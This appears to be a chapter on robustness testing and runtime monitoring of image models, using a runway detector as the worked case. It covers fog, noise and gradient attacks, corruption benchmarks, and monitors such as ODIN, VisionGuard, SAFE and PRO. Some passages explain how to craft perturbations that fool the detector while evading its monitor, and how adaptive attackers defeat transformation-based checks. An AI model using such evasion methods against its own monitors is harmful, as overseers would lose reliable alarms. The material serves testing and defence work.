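1. Choose the perturbation families from the register. For each row, ask which physical fault would break the assumption and which operation imitates that fault. The "clear daylight" row needs fog, darkening and noise. The approach-cone row needs errors in the position data, not in the image. No amount of blur turns a paved runway into a grass strip, so the markings row needs different images.
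2. Choose at least five severities, from no change to slightly beyond the worst that the ODD allows, in physical units where possible.
3. Run the detector and its monitors together on the same altered images. For each image, record whether the detector was wrong and whether a monitor raised an alarm.
4. Plot the error rate and the alarm rate against severity.
5. Record the severity at which the model fails before the monitor alarms. This is the lowest level at which the error rate exceeds the accepted limit and most errors raise no alarm.

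In the made-up results below, a tester adds synthetic fog to 1,000 clear runway images and accepts an error rate of up to 5 per cent.

| Visibility | Detector wrong | Monitor alarms | Detector wrong, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog added | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 20 km | 4% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 10 km | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 km | 35% | 20% | 18% |
| 2 km | 80% | 95% | 3% |
| 1 km | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The severity to record is 10 kilometres, where the detector exceeds the error limit and five in six errors raise no alarm. By 2 kilometres, the alarms have caught up with the errors. A tester who tried only clear air and 1-kilometre fog would have missed the dangerous range. The last column is necessary because errors and alarms can be equally frequent but occur on different images.

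### Noise and blur

Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to every pixel:

x′ = x + σn,

where each entry of n is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength. The tester then clips values that leave the valid range. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, link this noise to low light. They list two relatives: shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause and which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

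Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This is a convolution, x′ = k ∗ x, where the kernel k holds the weights, which add up to one. A disc-shaped kernel simulates an out-of-focus lens, and a short, line-shaped one simulates a camera that moves during the exposure.

Blur spreads an edge over several pixels. If grass has brightness 0 and a runway has brightness 1, a row of pixels crossing the runway's edge might be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1. The total rise is still 1, but the largest step between adjacent pixels has fallen from 1 to ⅓. With a kernel n pixels wide, it falls to 1/n. Any filter in the network that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels therefore responds more weakly to the edge.

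Blur reduces the contrast of thin markings as well as their sharpness. Averaging each pixel with the ones on either side turns a painted stripe one pixel wide, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, into 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, so its peak contrast falls to a third. From 3 nautical miles, the "piano" stripes at a runway threshold may be no more than one pixel wide.

Blur weakens edges, but noise adds differences between neighbouring pixels, which edge statistics register as more edges. A frame that is both blurred and noisy could therefore have an ordinary amount of edges and pass the image-statistics monitor, so a few tests should combine perturbation families.

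### Fog

Fog weakens the light from the scene and adds scattered daylight, called airlight. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses the standard optical model, in which the foggy image I at pixel p is

I(p) = R(p)·t(p) + L·(1 − t(p)), with t(p) = e^(−βℓ(p)).

R is the clear scene, L is the airlight, ℓ is the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, and t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. The attenuation coefficient β sets the density. The model uses the same L everywhere, which is generally valid only during the day.

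*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) converts the coefficient β into visibility as 2.996/β, the distance at which t falls to 5 per cent, and notes that fog by definition means visibility below 1 kilometre.

That definition is too weak for a runway camera. Visibility of 2 kilometres does not officially count as fog, but only 0.02 per cent of the runway's light reaches an aircraft 3 nautical miles away. At 10 kilometres of visibility, the share is 19 per cent at the far end of the approach cone and 96 per cent at the near end. A single error rate for "light fog" therefore averages over very different images, so the tester should plot errors against distance as well as visibility.

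The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which photographs rarely include. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) added fog to rendered street scenes, whose depth data have no gaps, and judged the result far more realistic than fog added to photographs with incomplete depth. It also describes two sources of error. Datasets commonly store the distance from the image plane, which is shorter than the distance from the camera for pixels away from the centre, by about 13 per cent at 30 degrees off axis. And if the software estimates L from a cloudless sky, the fog looks blue. For runway images with a recorded position and attitude, such as those in LARD, a tester could calculate the distance to each ground pixel by assuming flat terrain.

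### One-step and multi-step gradient attacks

Adversarial perturbations are useful even where an attack is unlikely, because they give an estimate of how small a change to the input can cause an error. They do not imitate camera faults.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one step. The tester computes the gradient of the model's error J with respect to each pixel, which shows whether brightening that pixel would make the error larger or smaller, and then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

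x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes as a multi-step variant of this method, repeats a smaller step of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = P[xₖ + α·sign(∇J(xₖ))].

If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, P moves it back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trains networks on the images this search produces. Recomputing the gradient helps because the worst direction at the start may not stay the worst. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave much less linearly along the one-step attack's direction than along a random one.

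For a runway detector, J can be the error measure that the developers minimised in training. To test the monitor as well, the tester can subtract the monitor's alarm score from J, which steers the search towards mistakes that raise no alarm.

### ImageNet-C and its extension to detectors

The practice of testing with a fixed menu of corruptions comes largely from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. It has 15 corruptions at five severities each:

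- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Researchers should not train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network performs on changes that were absent from its training data. The benchmark provides four other corruptions for tuning. Its fog is a random cloud texture with no depth, so in a runway image it would obscure the near end as much as the far end.

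Some corruptions are harder than others, so the error measure divides by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet. If E(s,c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c),

and the mean corruption error averages this over the 15 corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. Suppose a network has error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent at the five severities, and AlexNet has 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The corruption error is 250/350, or 71 per cent, which looks like progress. But if the clean error rates are 24 and 44 per cent, both networks lose the same amount at every severity, and the relative corruption error is 100 per cent.

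ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7 per cent, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness between AlexNet and the ResNet family. The later networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three detection datasets and averaged a detector's average precision over all 75 settings. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, kept 60 per cent of its clean score on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC, 50 per cent on COCO and only 33 per cent on the street scenes of Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. A runway also appears small at the start of an approach.

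They also tested detectors on a version of Cityscapes with depth-based synthetic fog. The score fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2 at a visibility of about 600 metres (β = 0.005 per metre), 25.1 at 300 metres (β = 0.01) and 18.7 at 150 metres (β = 0.02). The score in the densest fog was still about half the clear-air score because cars and pedestrians are often close to the camera. In the same fog, the runway would not be visible to a landing aircraft's camera for almost the whole approach.

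### Choosing severities

ImageNet-C's levels 1 to 5 are settings of each generator, and level 3 blur is not equivalent to level 3 fog in any physical sense. For a particular camera, a tester can do better by starting from something measurable:

- For fog, use visibility in metres.
- For motion blur, multiply the fastest rotation by the exposure time. An aircraft pitching at 5 degrees per second turns by 0.05 degrees in 10 milliseconds, which is 2 pixels if each pixel spans 0.025 degrees.
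- For noise, photograph an evenly lit grey card in the dimmest light that the ODD allows, and take the standard deviation of the pixel values.

Signal-to-noise ratios put different kinds of noise in a test on one scale, and *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) uses them this way.

The average change per pixel is a poor substitute for these quantities. Michaelis and colleagues found that a detector tended to keep slightly more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixels more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but preserve local structure, while impulse noise greatly harms detection even though it alters few pixels.

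Studies of semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, often report only severity level 3. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, explain that level 1 is too weak for the task and level 5 too strong. A middle level makes sense for ranking many models, because a test that all of them pass or all of them fail does not separate them. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, an adversarial attack with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel made almost every segmentation model fail completely, so the results did little to show which model was better.

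For one system on one aircraft, testing at a single perturbation level is not enough. In the made-up fog results, a test at only 5 kilometres would have shown that the detector fails there, but not that problems begin at 10 kilometres.

### Why random noise misses the worst case

Suppose the detector's runway score were a weighted sum of pixel values, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Random noise with standard deviation ε raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others, so most of the effects cancel and the score changes with a standard deviation of only ε·√(Σwᵢ²).

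A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels has d = 150,528 values. If the weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the average of |wᵢ| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average of wᵢ² is 1. The attacker then moves the score by about 0.80·d·ε = 120,100ε, while one standard deviation of noise moves it by about √d·ε = 388ε. The ratio, √(2d/π), is about 310.

Sampling more noise patterns barely helps, because the most extreme of a million random patterns would typically move the score by about 5 standard deviations, roughly a sixtieth of what the attacker achieves.

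Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise did little to protect their handwritten-digit network against the one-step attack. The network originally misclassified 89.4 per cent of attacked images. After training with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel as the attack, the error rate was 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise. Training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

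A factor of √d also appears in results about real classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary between classes curves only gently, a random step must be about √d times as long as the worst-case step to change the answer. Their experiments on deep networks closely matched this result. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtained the same scaling for random noise and linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. The figure of 310 applies only to the linear example, because real networks are not linear over the whole distance.

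Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input. The smallest change that causes an error is then about √(d/m) times as large as when the attacker can search every dimension, so an attacker searching 1 per cent of the dimensions needs a change only about 10 times as large. Even this restricted search finds far more harmful changes than random sampling does.

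### How noise errors and adversarial errors are linked

Although random noise almost never lands on the nearest error, the error rate under noise can still indicate how near that error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a classifier with a flat boundary at distance D from a clean image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is normal with standard deviation σ. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, then

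D = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and 1 per cent errors, D is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, lies 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away from the original. An error rate that sounds small therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer than the noisy images themselves.

Ford and colleagues checked this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They measured the noise level at which 1 per cent of an image's noisy copies failed, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. A theorem about normal distributions gives a bound without assuming a flat boundary. If a share μ of noisy images are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound holds for any model, but it applies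 only to the noisy images and guarantees nothing about the clean one.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to attacks. For example, if only one noisy copy in a million fails at σ = 0.1, the linear formula still predicts an error at a distance of 0.48, less than a tenth of the distance to a typical noisy copy. No practical noise test could rule out a failure rate that low.

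The link between resistance to attacks and resistance to corruptions is also much weaker for corruptions other than noise. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against noise and blur but reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found only a modest correlation between segmentation models' resistance to attacks and their resistance to corruptions, and only for attacks that limit the total size of the change, not for those that limit the change per pixel. A model that does well against PGD therefore still needs to be tested with fog.

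Testing with noise helps check whether an adversarial attack works. Several published defences appeared to resist gradient attacks only because they made the gradients vanish, which left the attack's search with nothing to follow. Ford and colleagues tested such defences with Gaussian noise and found that none improved accuracy on the noisy images. If an attack on the runway detector causes few errors but moderate noise causes many, the attack is most likely not working.

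### A driving model under noise, fog and darkness

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, May 2026) tested a model and a candidate alarm together at several perturbation severities. The model, Alpamayo R1, is a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters, which means it takes in camera images and produces both a driving action and text. It plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points and explains it in a sentence such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking".

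Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered each of 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways, applying the same alteration to all camera views. They measured the effect on the planned path in two ways. Position error is the average distance between the planned points and the path actually driven, and it was 2.00 metres on clean images. Deviation is how far the path planned from the altered images differs from the path planned from the clean ones. The alarm went off when the explanation changed by even one word, and they tested whether it caught deviations above 5 metres. For the AUROC they used a graded score, the similarity between the words of the two explanations.

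| Perturbation | Position error | Deviation above 5 m | Explanation changed | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% | 0.873 | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% | 0.864 | 3.7% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 34.7% | 31.9% | 0.813 | 10.2% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 51.7% | 39.0% | 0.754 | 12.8% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% | 0.749 | 10.2% |
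| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 48.5% | 35.0% | 0.744 | 11.3% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 61.0% | 45.4% | 0.717 | 18.9% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% | 0.681 | 27.1% |

The alarm was least accurate under the conditions that changed the planned paths most. From the mildest noise to the most severe, its AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.681, and the share of large deviations it missed rose from 21 to 37 per cent. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that under heavy noise the language part of the model falls back on common phrases and keeps producing fluent explanations while the planned path deviates. The explanations also sounded as confident on corrupted images as on clean ones.

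Paths differed by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures are larger than the typical shift at a single point, because the published formula combines the differences at all 64 points into one length. A shift of 0.6 metres at every point counts as 5 metres, and 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical shift of 2.7 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a 5-metre deviation as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but this does not follow from the formula. A path that moved is also not necessarily worse. Under the heaviest noise, 70.6 per cent of paths moved by more than the threshold, but the average position error rose by only 0.30 metres.

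They fit a straight line to the position error at the four noise levels, with a slope of 0.0048 metres per unit of σ. However, the error rises by 0.06, 0.09 and 0.14 metres between successive levels, so its growth seems to accelerate, and extending the line beyond σ = 70 would probably underestimate the error.

The alarm needs a clean copy of the frame because it compares the explanation for the altered image with the explanation for the same image before alteration. A car in fog has only the foggy image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and do not claim to have a deployable monitor. They propose comparing explanations across successive frames, or training a small classifier to predict large deviations using only the explanation, but they tested neither. Comparing frames could fail when fog thickens slowly, because neighbouring frames would differ little. The model also needed 8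 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor. The AUROC values therefore measure how closely changes in the text accompany changes in the path, and a monitor in a real car might do much worse.

### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to test with severities that no camera produces. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, noise with σ = 70 has a standard deviation of more than a quarter of the range. Priyadershi and Frtunikj intend it to represent severe amplification in low light, but the runway camera's ODD requires clear daylight, so noise that strong would more likely come from a broken sensor. Such a test also overstates the monitor's performance, because very strong noise is easy to detect. Severities should come from measurements of the camera, though even realistic settings may not resemble real weather.

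Another mistake is to test with corruptions that the developers used in training. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on noisy images rose from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent. Results can be inflated even without Gaussian noise in the test. Average accuracy over the eleven other corruptions they reported rose by 7.6 points, from 45.0 to 52.6 per cent, but two of these, shot noise and impulse noise, resemble Gaussian noise. Without those two, the gain is 3.0 points. The developer should therefore disclose every augmentation used in training, and the tester should reserve whole families of corruptions for testing, not just particular strengths.

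An average can hide poor results on individual families of corruption. In the same experiment, the overall score rose, but accuracy fell from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent in fog and from 45.2 to 39.0 per cent under contrast changes. That could be a bad trade for a runway camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their benchmark score weights all 15 equally, so frosted glass counts as much as fog. Agnihotri and colleagues report the worst score across all corruptions alongside the mean. Averages over scenes also need to be reported with the worst score, since the driving model's position error rose most when it had to obey a stop signal or follow another vehicle.

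File formats can also distort the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network correctly classified 57 per cent of images with the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10 per cent of the published files, although people can hardly see the difference. The tester should add each perturbation at the point where the fault would occur. If the aircraft compresses frames before they reach the detector, the tester should add sensor noise before compression. Otherwise, the test images should stay uncompressed.

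## Perturbing inputs during operation to expose unfamiliar ones

Unlike the monitors described so far, a runtime probe slightly alters the camera frame and treats a large change in the model's output as a sign that the frame is unfamiliar. The engineer doesn't need a list of hazards, but does need a reason to believe that a network's outputs are less stable on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

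The monitor usually compares confidence when it checks a classifier, but with a detector it can also compare boxes. Suppose mild compression shifts a 100-pixel-wide box sideways by 10 pixels. The old and new boxes share 90 pixels of width and together span 110, a ratio of 0.82. A 10-pixel-wide box, from the far end of the approach, drops to the same ratio after a one-pixel shift, so the threshold should depend on distance.

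### ODIN: nudging the image towards higher confidence

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to ordinary softmax confidence. The first is temperature scaling. The monitor divides every class score fᵢ by a number T before applying softmax:

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T).

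Suppose a network gives a familiar photograph of a dog scores of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, and gives an unfamiliar image scores of 5, 2 and 2. At T = 1, the unfamiliar image has the higher confidence, 0.91 against 0.88, because the dog resembles a cat. At T = 1000, the familiar image has the higher confidence, 0.3347 against 0.3340. With a large T, the ranking depends on how far the top score exceeds the average of the others, so a single close competing score matters less.

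The second change is to the image:

x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇ log S(x; T)),

where S is the largest softmax value. This is the one-step gradient attack in reverse. It raises confidence in whatever answer the network has already given, so it needs no label. To first order, log S rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, which therefore gain more. For example, if two images both have confidence 0.60 at T = 1, and their slopes add up to 100 and 40, a nudge of ε = 0.0012 raises them to about 0.68 and 0.63.

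On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, ODIN cut FPR@95 from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent. It helped much less when the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and tested it on the other 20, FPR@95 fell only from 84.1 to 81.1 per cent. The perturbation may also matter less than the other half of the method, temperature scaling, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) judges to be generally better at separating the two groups.

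Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images set aside from each unfamiliar dataset. A developer cannot do that for a hazard that nobody has photographed. However, Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes the need for unfamiliar images by picking the ε that raises scores most on familiar validation images.

### Comparing outputs before and after a transformation

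A monitor can also apply an ordinary image operation, which needs no gradient. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compares a model's predictions on an image before and after a filter removes some detail, and treats a large difference as a sign of an attack. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) uses horizontal blur, mirroring, gamma correction, greyscale conversion and contrast changes.

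Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, reduce the idea to four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image and keep its softmax output p.
2. Compress the image lightly, as a JPEG of quality 92.
3. Run the classifier on the compressed image to get q.
4. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), in both directions, and raise an alarm if the smaller value reaches a threshold.

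If compression changes the output from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.88, 0.12), the smaller divergence is about 0.002. If compression instead changes the output to (0.60, 0.40), the smaller divergence is 0.23.

Kantaros and colleagues built VisionGuard to detect adversarial images. On handwritten digits, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.96, depending on the attack. Larger perturbations from the one-step attack were harder to detect, with AUROC falling from 0.76 at a perturbation size of 0.05 to 0.57 at 0.2. This is probably because a large perturbation moves the image so far past the boundary between classes that light compression does not bring it back.

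The method can also catch ordinary mistakes. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) reports that a classifier's output generally stays the same under such transformations when it is correct and tends to change when it is wrong. Instability is therefore as much a sign of error as of unfamiliarity. This suits a runway camera because an unfamiliar runway can still be within the detector's scope.

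The detector must tolerate the transformation on ordinary approaches. Blur would be a poor choice at 3 nautical miles because it can erase "piano" stripes one pixel wide and trigger alarms on normal frames. A mirror image is safer if the training set included mirrored runways, but the monitor must flip the box from the mirrored image back before comparing the two boxes.

### SAFE: perturbing only the training images

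Gradient perturbations can also be used to train a monitor that doesn't perturb inputs during operation. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) applies a one-step attack to each training image of an already trained object detector. It then trains a small network to distinguish the detector's activations on clean objects from its activations on the same objects after the attack. In operation, this network scores every box that the detector draws. Its training data contains no unfamiliar objects, so the attacked images stand in for them.

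The activations come from only four layers in a standard detector. Each has a shortcut connection, which helps to preserve differences between inputs, and batch normalisation, which rescales values using the mean and variance of the training data. If a unit had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, an activation of 5 from an unfamiliar object becomes a normalised value of 6, which is easy to notice. In one test, FPR@95 was 20.1 per cent with these four layers and 26.7 per cent with all 60.

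In that test, Wilson and colleagues used a detector trained on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC and took unfamiliar objects from OpenImages, another photograph collection. On a second detector design, SAFE reduced FPR@95 from 48.3 to 17.7 per cent compared with VOS, a leading method that requires retraining the detector. The result was weaker when the unfamiliar objects came from COCO. SAFE still had a better FPR@95 than VOS, at 36.3 per cent against 47.8, but its AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was worse, at 0.870 against 0.890.

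If the attack is too small, the monitor cannot learn the difference between clean and attacked objects, and if it is too large, it destroys the content. Wilson and colleagues found that a wide range of attack sizes worked on one of their two detector designs, but they used a setting eight times smaller on the other. A developer would have to search again for a size that works on a runway detector. Like the activation monitor that Dario and colleagues built, SAFE cannot flag a runway that the detector misses.

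### PRO: searching for the lowest score nearby

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reverse ODIN's direction. Their method, Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), tries to lower the network's confidence, on the premise that confidence falls further on unfamiliar images. Let g(x) be a score that is high for familiar images, such as the maximum softmax probability. PRO replaces it with the lowest score within a small distance of the image:

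g*(x) = min g(x + δ), over all δ that change no pixel by more than ε.

Nobody can check every δ, so PRO approximates the minimum with K gradient steps:

1. Compute the score of the current image and record it.
2. Compute the slope of the score with respect to each pixel.
3. Lower each pixel by ε where the slope is positive and raise it by ε where the slope is negative.
4. Repeat until K steps are complete, and record the last score.
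5. Return the lowest score recorded, and raise an alarm if it is below the threshold.

This made-up run uses ε = 0.01 and K = 3 on an unfamiliar image of two pixels, a and b. Near this image, the score is 0.70 + 700(a − 0.518)² + 500(b − 0.494)².

| Step | a | b | Slope in a | Slope in b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | −25.2 | +6.0 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −11.2 | −4.0 | 0.753 |
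| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +2.8 | +6.0 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | not needed | not needed | 0.753 |

The third step overshoots, so PRO returns the lowest score, 0.721, instead of the last one. If a familiar image also starts at 0.945 but its score surface is ten times flatter, the same steps reach a low of 0.922. A threshold of 0.85 would accept both images on plain confidence but reject the unfamiliar one on PRO's score.

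The run also shows that the algorithm can exceed the formula's limit. At step 2, pixel a has moved by 0.02, twice that limit, because the algorithm never pulls pixels back to within ε of their starting values. In practice ε is much smaller. For plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues list a step of 0.0003 on normalised pixel values, with K = 3.

### PRO's results

Chen and colleagues applied PRO to four softmax-based scores and tested them on six unfamiliar datasets. The scores include plain confidence (PRO-MSP) and generalised entropy (PRO-GEN), which also uses the probabilities of the other classes. The table gives FPR@95 in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 resembles the training images, while MNIST consists of handwritten digits. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's activations are from those of stored training images.

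| Method | Standard: CIFAR-100 | Standard: MNIST | Standard: average of six | Robust: CIFAR-100 | Robust: average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 53.1 | 23.6 | 37.2 | 44.9 | 32.9 |
| ODIN | 77.0 | 23.8 | 63.8 | 75.5 | 68.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 37.6 | 20.1 | 27.5 | 45.5 | 30.0 |
| PRO-MSP | 38.2 | 28.7 | 31.4 | 30.9 | 26.4 |
| PRO-GEN | 37.4 | 24.1 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 19.8 |

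On the standard network, PRO makes plain confidence much better at rejecting CIFAR-100 images but worse at rejecting handwritten digits, and the nearest-neighbour detector has the best average. On the robust network, PRO-GEN is clearly ahead.

ODIN performed much worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in its original evaluation. On resized Tiny ImageNet images, Liang and colleagues reported an FPR@95 of 7.5 per cent with one network and 25.5 per cent with another, while Chen and colleagues measured 75.4 per cent with a third network on images from the same collection. Chen and colleagues explain that ODIN raises the network's confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, while confidence on familiar images is already near the maximum and cannot rise much.

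Chen and colleagues describe the robust network as adversarially trained, but they selected it from a public ranking for its accuracy under common corruptions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The gain also depends on the metric. On this network, PRO-MSP lowered average FPR@95 by 6.5 points compared with plain confidence, but average AUROC didn't change from 0.916.

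The advantage mostly disappeared on three other robust networks. On the best of them, PRO-MSP raised the average FPR@95 from 21.4 per cent with plain confidence to 23.1 per cent. On another, it raised the average from 25.2 to 29.1 per cent. Both networks combine several models, and their plain confidence already separated the groups well. On the third, PRO-MSP made almost no difference.

PRO also helps less as the number of classes grows. On a standard network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, PRO-MSP raised FPR@95 on similar-looking unfamiliar images from 54.8 to 56.1 per cent. On a standard ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, it lowered FPR@95 from 65.7 to 65.0 per cent for similar-looking images but raised it from 51.5 to 52.9 per cent for more distinct ones. It helped more on an ImageNet network trained with an augmentation method called PixMix, lowering FPR@95 from 65.9 to 63.4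 per cent for similar-looking images and from 51.1 to 47.2 per cent for more distinct ones. When Chen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to networks with different numbers of classes, confidence on familiar images fell further in the networks with more classes, which leaves PRO a smaller gap for separating them from unfamiliar images.

A runway detector has very few classes, which may favour PRO. But these tests used classifiers, and a detector's score also depends on where it places the box.

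### Are unfamiliar inputs less stable?

Training gives a reason to expect familiar images to be stable. Adversarial training keeps the loss low even under the worst small perturbation. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the right class. Chen and colleagues show that if the average worst-case loss on familiar images is below E, and the network's top class is the right one, then the average worst-case confidence is above e^(−E), which is 0.905 for E = 0.1. Training imposes no similar bound on unfamiliar images. They also measured larger falls on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones in a network without adversarial training, and suggest that ordinary training also smooths the score around familiar images.

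The bound is an average, so some familiar images can still be unstable. It implies that training has not made unfamiliar images stable, but they may be stable anyway.

Softmax can make a perturbation lower confidence more on a familiar input than on an unfamiliar one, the reverse of the expected pattern. With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the top score's lead over the other. Suppose a small perturbation cuts m by 1 on each of two frames. The first shows a real runway in haze, familiar but ambiguous, with m = 1, and its confidence falls from 0.73 to 0.50. The second shows a straight road that the detector has mistaken for a runway, with m = 7, and its confidence falls only from 0.999 to 0.998. A probe that flags large drops in confidence would raise an alarm on the runway and accept the road. Schotschneider and colleagues name confident errors on unfamiliar inputs as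 the main limit of output-based monitors, and a probe that relies on the output has the same limit.

This suggests that stability may be only another measure of confidence. If every perturbation reduced m by the same amount, PRO would lower all the scores without changing their order, and FPR@95 would stay the same. But FPR@95 fell from 53.1 to 38.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, so PRO adds some information on that network. The extra information can also make detection worse, as the rise in FPR@95 on handwritten digits shows.

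ODIN's premise conflicts with PRO's. Liang and colleagues found that, among images with the same confidence, familiar ones tend to have steeper slopes. A single small step that lowers confidence should then lower it more for familiar images, which is the opposite of what PRO needs. Both findings could be true, since they come from different networks and PRO takes several steps, over which the initial slope may not predict the total drop. Even so, an engineer should check the direction of the effect before building a monitor around it, which takes only a few hundred ordinary frames and a few hundred difficult ones.

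### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who ignores the monitor often leaves the altered image close to a boundary between classes, where light compression or a gradient step can change the model's answer. An attacker who knows about the monitor can search for an image that the model misreads both before and after the transformation. *Feature Squeezing* limits its detection claims to attacks that do not adapt to it. Kantaros and colleagues largely exclude attackers who know the defence, but they report preliminary success with randomly chosen transformations, which the attacker cannot predict exactly.

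To defeat PRO, the attacker has to find an image for which the model's confidence stays high throughout the image's neighbourhood. This takes more computation because each candidate needs its own inner search, but nothing in PRO rules out such an image.

### A consistency check on robot models

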